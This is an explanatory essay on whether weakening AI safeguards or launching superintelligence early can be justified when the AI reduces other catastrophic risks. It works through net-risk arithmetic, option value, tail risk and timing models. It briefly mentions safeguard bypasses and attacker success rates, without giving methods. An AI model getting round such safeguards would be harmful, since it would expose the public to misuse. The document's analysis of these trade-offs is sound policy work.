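# Can weaker AI safeguards be justified when the AI reduces other risks?

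## What is being traded, and against what

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, train those models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, limit who gets access, monitor for misuse, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Holding a model back until better protection is ready is also a safeguard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies whose published policies commit them to such measures.

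Safeguards have drawbacks, and some developers and theorists argue that these include some loss of safety. A capable enough system might find software flaws before attackers do, or shorten the search for a vaccine. If a safeguard blocks or delays that work, people stay exposed to dangers the system could have reduced. It might then be right to release the system sooner, or with weaker safeguards, than would be ideal if its own dangers were the only ones to consider.

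The argument concerns *catastrophic risk*, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting breakdown of society or human extinction. Some definitions set a lower threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), for example, mentions tens of thousands of deaths. The argument is narrower than the usual case for weighing AI's benefits against its harms, because it compares catastrophic risks only with each other and leaves out benefits such as better education. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, recommends balancing benefits in fields such as agriculture, education and medicine against material risks, which means comparing unlike things.

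### What safeguards cost

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which makes the trade-off unusually easy to see. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Giving vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public gets is usually called *trusted access*.

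When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in mid-2026, it deliberately blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a classifier, a smaller AI system that recognises certain kinds of content, checks requests and outputs for risky material. When it flags something, a less capable model takes over. But dangerous and useful biology look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier broad enough to catch a careful attacker will therefore also block many doctors and students.

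In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Users should notice the change mainly when they ask everyday health and classroom questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That professional work is what matters for catastrophic risk, because helping someone understand a lab result benefits them but doesn't make the next pandemic less likely.

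Anthropic could have withheld the whole model until it had built a more precise filter, instead of using the blunt one. It estimates that this would have delayed release by weeks or months.

Filters also interfere with work outside the subject they are meant to cover. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports from Anthropic's results that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks had no cyber content. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to an older model. On one test suite, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. This itself harms safety, because outside testing is one way people learn how dangerous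 a model is.

The financial cost of safeguards is harder to estimate. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that safeguards can be expensive and slow, and that companies may fear losing ground to rivals with lighter safeguards, but that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Each revision of a classifier requires employees, outside experts and retraining, and the classifier then has to run on live traffic.

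### Why some risk remains

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, while inherent risk is the level before any protection. Most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems in these terms, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). No design can eliminate every hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a system is safe, assigns the remaining risk to a "risk owner", who must either accept it or spend more on reducing it.

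The risk that remains after safeguards are in place can be considerable with AI. Developers layer their defences so that one may catch what another misses, but determined attackers still get through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts skilled attackers' success rate at about half when they have ten attempts. Developers can close particular holes quickly. After a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards led the United States to impose export controls on the model, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against one known attack, but the classifier still misses some attempts, and the figure doesn't show how well it would stop attacks that nobody has found yet. Choosing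 between strong and weak safeguards always means choosing between a smaller and a larger residual risk.

### Four measures of risk

People who disagree about how dangerous a model is often use different baselines. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk that a developer's system poses, whatever other developers do. *Marginal risk* is the risk the system adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Suppose a new model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but a rival's model already on sale could help just as much. The rival's model doesn't change the new model's absolute risk, but it may make the marginal risk small.

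Williams and colleagues point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. But a marginal figure is meaningless without its baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have variously compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline has practical consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that four leading developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near agreed danger points, some of them citing what competitors do.

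*Background risk* is the catastrophic risk the world would face without the deployment in question. It includes pandemics, nuclear war and the AI systems of everyone else. *Net risk* combines this with the effects of the deployment:

net risk = background risk + risk added − risk removed

A marginal-risk assessment normally covers only the middle term. The argument for weaker safeguards depends on the last one. (Simple addition and subtraction are good enough while the probabilities are small. With large ones, the calculation would have to allow for several catastrophes striking in the same period.)

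### How a deployment might lower risk

Anyone who appeals to net risk owes an account of which catastrophe becomes less likely, and how. There are five main routes:

- The system could replace background dangers. If a very capable AI would end or greatly reduce the threat of pandemics or nuclear war, every year without it is another year of exposure.
- It could displace less careful rivals, by drawing users, money and influence away from developers whose systems are more dangerous. This works only if those users really move.
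- It could strengthen defenders, for example by finding flaws in widely used software in time for someone to fix them.
- It could speed up protective science, such as work on vaccines or on detecting new pathogens.
- It could improve AI safety itself, by testing other models or by helping researchers find ways to control more capable successors.

*Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (2023), Alexander Saeri's write-up of a talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, presents a similar idea. Garfinkel sorted the ways of reducing AI risk into better safety knowledge, better defences, and better constraints on how people develop and use AI. He argued that these can substitute for one another, so stringent constraints may be less necessary where knowledge and defences are well advanced. This is probably the soundest basis for relaxing a safeguard, but it assumes that the defences are in place before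 the constraint is loosened. A developer who loosens the constraint so that the AI can build the defences is relying on protection that doesn't exist yet. If the defences are late, Garfinkel's argument implies that other protections may have to compensate.

### The same system under strong safeguards

Suppose one of these routes works, and a system with weak safeguards removes more risk than it adds. The system is then better than no system, but that is not enough to justify the weak safeguards. The right comparison is with the same system under strong safeguards. Only the benefits that strong safeguards would block or delay can count in favour of weak ones, because the system would provide the rest anyway.

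Put as a condition, weak safeguards give the lower net risk only if

(risk removed with weak − risk removed with strong) > (risk added with weak − risk added with strong)

Background risk, however high, matters to this choice only to the extent that weaker safeguards would let the AI do more to reduce it.

An AI system with weak safeguards can lower total risk compared with having no system, yet leave it higher than strong safeguards would. In an invented example, the background risk is 3.0% over a decade. With strong safeguards, the system adds 0.2 percentage points and removes 0.5, leaving a risk of 2.7%. With weak safeguards, it adds 0.6 and removes 0.8, leaving 2.8%.

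| | Risk added | Risk removed, as promised | Net risk | Net risk if half the promised reduction occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Strong safeguards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.75% + 0.2 = 2.95% |
| Weak safeguards | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.8% | 2.6% + 0.6 = 3.2% |

If everything goes as promised, the weak version lowers the risk to 2.8%, and its developer can truthfully claim to have made the world safer than it would have been without the system. But the strong version lowers the risk further, to 2.7%, because weakening the safeguards adds 0.4 percentage points of danger and only 0.3 of protection.

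If only half of each promised reduction occurs, the strong version ends at 2.95%, barely better than not deploying, and the weak version ends at 3.2%, which is worse than not deploying. With these figures, the strong version beats not deploying if more than 40% of its promised reduction occurs, while the weak version needs more than 75%. The weak version would beat the strong one only if both reductions were over a third larger than promised.

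A system that is less useful than expected for vaccine research might also be less useful for advising on weapons, which would be a reason to halve the harms as well as the benefits. Halving both gives 2.85% for strong safeguards and 2.9% for weak, so the order stays the same. There is also some reason to expect benefits to fall short more often than harms. A vaccine has to pass its trials and reach people, and a software fix has to be installed, whereas misuse may need only one capable attacker.

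Weaker safeguards could still be justified. If the strong filters blocked so much protective work that the strong version removed only 0.3 points of risk, its net risk would be 2.9%, compared with 2.8% for the weak version. The dispute is then about how much protective work the filters block. Comparing Fable and Mythos helps here because they are the same model with different safeguards. But the 5.1-point gap between them is a difference in test scores, which can't be converted into a change in catastrophic risk.

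Trusted access further reduces the need to relax public safeguards. If vetted laboratories can do most of the blocked work on a less restricted model, the public version can keep strong safeguards, and the only remaining reason to weaken them is to allow work that trusted access doesn't cover.

The same reasoning applies when the safeguard is delay. Three months is a fortieth of a decade, so if the weak version's 0.8 points of protection built up evenly over the decade, waiting three months would forfeit 0.02 points. The wait would be worth it if it lowered the added risk by more than that. Benefits may not build up evenly, and in an emergency most of them could come in the first few weeks. But the developer has to show that the benefits would come early, and cannot count the whole 0.8 points as lost by waiting.

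A developer may also not be the best judge of the sum, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but too dangerous for society to benefit. The weak version at 3.2% could well be in that valley if it sells.

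### Three questions for every case

No real system has figures this tidy. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because so many of the harms are hard to quantify. Comparing net risks is still the right thing to attempt, but three questions are a better guide to how far to trust the result than numerical precision is.

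The trade depends partly on whether people can undo the harm. A developer can withdraw a faulty filter or a hosted model, but not a released pathogen. Waiting also has *option value* (the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

Deployments can differ in how much of their expected harm is *tail risk*, the part that comes from very unlikely but extreme outcomes. Two deployments that each add 0.2 points can have very different worst possible outcomes.

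Before an AI is released, any reduction in other risks is only a forecast, often made by the company that wants to release it. After release, it should be possible to check whether the reduction occurred by counting, for example, flaws that defenders fixed before an attack or users who left a more dangerous rival.

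## Irreversible harm, extreme outcomes and mistaken estimates

Launching an AI can lower catastrophic risk on average and still be the wrong choice, because waiting might be better, the average might hide a tiny chance of an enormous loss, or the argument behind the figures might be wrong. Economists and philosophers studied these problems for forests, the climate and particle accelerators. Most of their reasoning applies to AI, with the complication that refusing to launch can also end in catastrophe.

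### What waiting is worth

Take an invented launch that turns out well with 90% probability and badly with 10%. The good outcome is worth +10, in whatever unit measures catastrophe avoided. The bad one is worth −60, and nobody can undo it. On average the launch is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

That is better than never launching. But the developer could also spend some months testing the system first. People go without its protection in the meantime, so the good outcome falls from 10 to 8. In return, the test catches a share *d* of the bad cases, and the developer cancels those launches and scores zero. Waiting is then worth

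0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − d) = 1.2 + 6d

This is more than 3 if d is above 0.3, so even a test that misses two out of three dangerous systems justifies the delay. If the test catches nothing, waiting loses 1.8. If the test also wrongly flags one good system in ten, d has to exceed 0.42 to justify the delay.

The result depends on the harm being permanent. If the developer could switch the system off after losing 15 instead of 60, launching at once would be worth 7.5, while waiting would be worth at most 7.2, even with a perfect test. That is a decent argument for launching a hosted model early and watching it closely, provided the harm stops when the model is switched off. The argument doesn't apply to published weights, because nobody can recall them.

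*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced this way of thinking to economics. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

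The mathematics is short. Suppose a planner can preserve a piece of wild land or develop it, and let P and D be the future benefits of each. A planner who expects to learn nothing picks the option with the better average. One who keeps the land for now, and learns the true values before deciding, can pick whichever turns out better. Option value is the difference:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

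where E means the average over all possibilities. It can't be negative, because choosing with the facts is never worse on average than choosing without them. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate it with a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco in Mexico, which might help breeders produce a perennial crop. On their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion and preserving it only $0.76 billion. The option value is still $328 million, because preservation has a one-in-four chance of paying off and the payoff could be very large. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits beat those of preservation by more than that.

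A positive option value does not prove that waiting is right. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrected another economist on this point. In the launch example, the option value is 6d, which is positive whenever the test catches anything, but the net gain from waiting is 6d − 1.8. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of an act, to be weighed with everything else. As Fisher and Hanemann point out, they never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible act.

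Delay also has no value if nobody can learn from it, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. The same chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value strengthened the case for conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. There are few such studies, so it's hard to know how typical that result is. Still, a developer with poor estimates of the basic harms and benefits should probably improve those first.

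Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for drilling a few wells. They thought most environmental decisions were different, since biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat. AI falls between these two cases. A laboratory can measure before release whether a model helps novices with virology, but it will struggle to predict what millions of users and a few determined attackers will try. It may learn more from a limited release, for example through trusted access, than from several more months of internal testing. A limited release also limits the damage, but only where the damage grows with the number of users, and one user may be enough to do the damage with a pathogen.

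### Very unlikely and very bad

Imagine two systems that each add a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe with system A kills a million people. One with system B usually kills a million too, but one time in a hundred it kills all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 2,000 for A and about 162,000 for B. Nearly 99% of B's total comes from an outcome with a probability of 1 in 50,000. The comparison therefore depends on that probability, and nobody can tell from tests or history whether it is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500,000.

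Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate policy has this problem too. Using 22 studies and some rough adjustments, he estimated about a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude. His "dismal theorem" concerns how such crude estimates affect a cost-benefit analysis.

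Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. The value now of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

M = βC^(−η)

where β discounts for time and η measures aversion to risk. The poorer the future, the more a spare unit is worth. For policy, what matters is the average of M over all possible futures. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve of known width, that average is finite. But nobody knows the width, and economists have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a distribution with a "fat tail", in which the probability of ever larger disasters falls only as a power of their size. The value of a spare unit, meanwhile, rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. The exponential always wins in the end, and the average is infinite.

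More data doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly improves estimates for the middle of the distribution, where most observations lie. By definition, there are few observations of catastrophes.

Because an infinite answer isn't useful, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption. He derives it from the price society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end, much as economists value a statistical life. With η at 2, a price of 100 times consumption per head gives a minimum of about 1% of today's consumption, and a price of 1,000 times gives about 0.1%. The minimum makes the average finite, but the average still depends on the price, and nobody knows the right price for civilisation. Weitzman proves that the average grows without limit as the price rises, however much data there is.

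The proof holds only if people cannot confidently set a ceiling on damage in advance, aversion to risk does not fade away as consumption approaches zero, and beliefs about the unknown width leave enough room for very large values. Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears when a risk affects only a small part of what people own, but human extinction is not such a risk.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. Nordhaus had also objected that the theorem's utility function can give extreme results. Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same function,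 so their results were fragile too.

Nordhaus sharpens the criticism in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he imagines a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's kind of utility function and no floor, they should pay however small the probability, even at 1 in 10^20. No society behaves like that, and it's hard to see why one should. Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make the average infinite. In his simplified version, the average stays finite as long as risk aversion, η, is less than k + 1, where *k* measures how quickly the tail thins out. He estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5 from economic collapses, mainly in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If k is 3, the theorem applies only if risk aversion is at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

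The asteroid example is the better argument, because the data from 188 countries provide little evidence about extinction. When national economies collapsed, other countries could still trade with them and send aid, and no data set that economists can collect will include human extinction.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss and is possible whether or not a developer launches an AI, both choices have an infinite expected loss and can't be ranked on that basis. Nordhaus notes that the theorem doesn't include policies, and that an asteroid nobody can stop has no bearing on the decision about what to do. Among extreme risks, only those that the launch decision would change matter to that decision.

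He does suggest a practical check. Planners might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault based on the earthquake that comes once a century, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the tail. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no stable answer and the result depends on the tail. A developer could test a net-risk estimate the same way, first leaving out all outcomes rarer than 1 in 1,000, then only those rarer than 1 in 10,000, and so on. If including rarer outcomes reverses a preference for weak safeguards, that preference is unreliable.

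### Precaution, and danger on both sides

Some theorists would put a rule of caution ahead of expected value when nobody can estimate the risk of extreme outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two such rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, regulators who know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. This turns option value into a legal principle. Under the second, regulators should take special care over the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people tend to neglect the expected harm from catastrophes and partly because the probabilities may be unknown.

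Both rules come with a warning that irreversible harms and worst cases can result from any option, including regulation. Sunstein had already raised this objection to stronger versions of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against anything that might do serious harm, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids a risky medicine, but it also forbids withholding the medicine from people who may die without it.

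In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) try to avoid this problem by reserving precaution for ruin, meaning harm that is both global and permanent. They leave local dangers to ordinary risk management, but require near-certainty of safety where harm could spread through the whole system. Part of their reasoning is that small risks add up when repeated. A 0.1% chance of ruin sounds tolerable once, but taking it a hundred times gives a 9.5% chance of ruin. This concern reasonably applies to the AI industry, which releases new models every few weeks.

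But a background risk of 0.1% a year also comes to 9.5% over a century. The rule from Taleb and his colleagues is clear when the AI could cause ruin and the danger it reduces is local. For example, a developer shouldn't accept a small chance of human extinction to prevent regional blackouts. However, uncontrolled AI and engineered pandemics could both cause ruin, so someone has to compare the probabilities.

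Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, applies the precautionary principle to AI that matches or exceeds human experts. He answers people who fear delaying its benefits by saying that it is better to find a cure for cancer a bit later than to risk everyone's death or the loss of democracy. This works well against arguments from health and prosperity. It doesn't answer someone who believes the delay itself might kill everyone, because a reply to that person needs figures.

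### When the estimate itself is wrong

Figures of this kind rest on arguments that may contain mistakes. Physicists had calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, posed practically no danger to the Earth. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) asked how far to trust such a tiny probability when the chance of a flaw in the reasoning might be far larger. They gave the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of no more than 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

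Their formula splits the probability of catastrophe in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a launch at 1 in 10,000. There is a 5% chance that the estimate rests on a bad argument, and in that case the risk is 2%. Then

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, eleven times the developer's estimate. Over 90% of it comes from the possibility of a bad argument. More precise calculation hardly helps: if the developer refined the estimate to 1 in a million, the true figure would still be about 1 in 1,000. A good outside review helps more. If it cut the chance of a bad argument from 5% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1 in 3,300.

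The 2% and the 5% are guesses. The risk when an argument is unsound is below 100% because its conclusion can still be true. But 5% looks too low for frontier AI. The case for the collider's safety relied on well-tested physics and on evidence from cosmic rays, which have been striking planets and stars for billions of years, whereas an AI developer has only months of tests on a system that is new each time.

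Mistakes also affect the expected benefits, though much less in proportion. If a launch is expected to remove 0.8 percentage points of background risk, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is bad and it removes nothing, the expected reduction is 0.76 points. The benefit falls by a twentieth, while the same 5% chance of error multiplies the added risk by eleven. This difference doesn't depend on pessimism, because a very small probability can rise by a lot but can only fall slightly. A trade that looks good because the added risk is tiny and the benefit large is therefore less secure than it appears.

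### What waiting can lose

Delaying a system can also cause irreversible harm. People could die in a pandemic that it could have stopped, and a dictatorship that takes hold in the meantime might be permanent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes these losses seriously in a 2026 essay that mostly argues for capability restraint, by which he means slowing or steering AI development so that safety research can keep up. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. He is most confident about what he calls building the brakes, which means making sure people can slow down if the evidence shows they need to. This has option value for civilisation as a whole, and it doesn't commit anyone to stopping now.

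Carlsmith starts from an ideal world in which a slowdown works perfectly and has no side effects. He assumes a 0.1% annual chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would eliminate that risk, a year's delay is worth it if the year's safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Counting the ordinary deaths that superintelligence might prevent, which he puts at 0.75% of people a year, raises the requirement to about one percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily manage this for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's timing model, which counts only the interests of people now alive, generally supports shorter delays.

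The launch example can also include background risk. With a test that catches half the bad cases, waiting is worth 4.2 and launching is worth 3. But some other catastrophe, also worth −60, might strike during the wait when launching would have prevented it. Waiting is still better unless the chance of this exceeds about 1.9%. At Carlsmith's 0.1% a year, the risk would take nearly nineteen years to reach that level. Background risk is therefore a reason to skip a few months of testing only if those months are unusually dangerous.

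Weaker AI safeguards might be justified when the AI reduces other risks. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about his own conclusion is that other risks could rise during a pause, for example if weaker AI systems had already spread the ability to make biological weapons. But he also expects that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous, so less would be lost by delaying it.

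In practice, restraint can itself do harm. An international slowdown might push AI development into a single project, or depend on one country with overwhelming military power to enforce it. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Progress might build up during a pause and then arrive too fast for society to adapt. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit some of these harms. He accepts that they could make the available forms of restraint a bad choice overall, even while there is still a significant risk that advanced AI would escape human control.

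Restraint may also work only temporarily. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI does the research. He thinks that a large coalition could maintain restraint for a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research anyway.

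Whether a country benefits from waiting depends on what other countries do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country races and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to race, racing looks better than letting it win. If the rival will hold back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a country that cares about survival has good reason to hold back too, even without a treaty. The danger is that both countries race because each expects the other to.

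Carlsmith also objects to keeping restraint in place until there is a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Background risk continues in the meantime, so each further delay needs its own justification. In the launch example, a system that has passed a test which catches half the bad cases is worth 4.4 if the developer launches it then. If a second round of testing reduced the benefit by another two points, it would have to catch more than 60% of the remaining bad cases to be worth the wait. That is twice the share needed to justify the first round, because fewer bad cases are left to find.

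## Launching superintelligence early to escape other dangers

For superintelligence, the main safeguard in dispute is delaying the launch. If a launch goes wrong, there might be nobody left to correct it, so developers have strong reason to keep working on safety first. But a safe superintelligence might prevent wars and pandemics that would otherwise kill everyone, and people go without that protection while they wait.

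Theorists distinguish *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from *transition risk*, which people take once, when they leave that condition. The yearly chance of nuclear war is a state risk, and the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone is a transition risk. Waiting adds to state risk but reduces transition risk if safety research is making progress.

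### The best moment to launch

Binder published a very simple model of this trade in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among the forerunners of his own. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly chance δ of extinction from causes other than AI. The probability of surviving until year t is then e^(−δt). Let r(t) be the probability that a launch in year t kills everyone. Humanity comes through only if it survives until the launch and the launch succeeds:

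P(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − r(t))

As time passes, the first factor shrinks at the rate δ. The second grows at the rate −r′/(1 − r), where r′ is the yearly change in r, a negative number while research is reducing the risk. Waiting pays for as long as the second factor grows faster than the first shrinks. The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal:

−r′/(1 − r) = δ

This is almost the same as Carlsmith's rule for an ideal slowdown.

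Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, so that r = 0.1e^(−0.1t). The condition then becomes r = δ/(0.1 + δ). If background risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait about 23 years and launch at a risk of about 1%. Waiting raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90% to nearly 97%. If background risk is 1% a year, it is best to wait only about one year, when the launch risk is still about 9%, and waiting improves the overall chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

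The best wait is therefore one year if the background risk of extinction is 1% a year and 23 years if it is 0.1%, and nobody can estimate that risk to within a factor of ten. Launching after one year when the risk is really 0.1% lowers the chance of survival by about six percentage points. Waiting the full 23 years when the risk is really 1% lowers it by more, about eleven points. But a person who is still waiting can change the plan when better evidence arrives, so waiting has some option value that this simple model leaves out.

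A government might also use its own chance of destruction, rather than humanity's, as δ. If it sees a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that would destroy the country, it will accept a 9% launch risk when the best level for humanity is 1%. Progress on safety can then backfire, because a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade such a government to launch at once, before other countries have time to dissuade it.

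All of this assumes that a successful launch ends background risk. If it ends only part of that risk, δ in the condition should include only that part. Suppose superintelligence halves the background risk. If that risk starts at 0.1% a year, the best wait rises from 23 years to 30, and if it starts at 1% a year, the best wait rises from one year to more than seven. If the launch removes none of the background risk, other dangers are no reason to launch. If Carlsmith is right that danger could persist after a safe launch, the wait should be longer.

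The model also implies that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous the system is, because a constant yearly risk of extinction makes extinction certain in the long run. That conclusion fails if vaccines, arms control or less powerful AI can lower the yearly risk.

### Growth and longer lives

Economists have analysed this tradeoff in terms of wealth. As societies get richer, each extra purchase adds less to people's lives but an extra year of life stays valuable, so people spend a larger share of their income on safety and health. Bostrom describes how Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2020, arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils" in which it can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In his model, faster growth can shorten this period and improve long-run survival, even if it increases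 the danger in the near term. This benefit depends on people spending their new wealth on safety, so the model does little to justify a developer cutting safety spending to grow faster.

In Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If rich people gain little from becoming richer, growth is not worth much danger. But if the AI also lowers ordinary death rates, the total risk worth accepting rises greatly. Longer life is also the main benefit in Bostrom's paper.

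### Surgery on everyone

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the risk of death accumulates every day, and a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. The patient might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades.

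Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. From an *impersonal* standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, human extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents all later generations. Bostrom built much of his reputation on impersonal arguments. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

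His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

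(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%.

The 97% cut-off depends on the assumption that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would fall to about 33%. Bostrom doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk. When a critic read it that way, Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy, and ignores much else that matters.

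Bostrom mentions war and new bioweapons among the dangers that superintelligence could reduce, but nearly all the benefit in his figures comes from curing aging and disease. He is therefore weighing the risk of a catastrophe against ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. That is a serious moral argument, but it doesn't show that an early launch would make catastrophe less likely.

### How long to wait

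A choice between now and never is also the wrong comparison if safety research can lower the risk first. Bostrom's next model allows for this. If research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate k, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

This is close to Binder's condition, but it uses the ordinary death rate instead of the extinction rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 years to live. The table shows his best waiting times, along with launch thresholds calculated from the formula.

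| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait before launch is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, people launch when it is about 1%. The wait can also be short when research is very slow, because people would die waiting for little improvement. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people launch even if there is a two-in-three chance that everyone dies.

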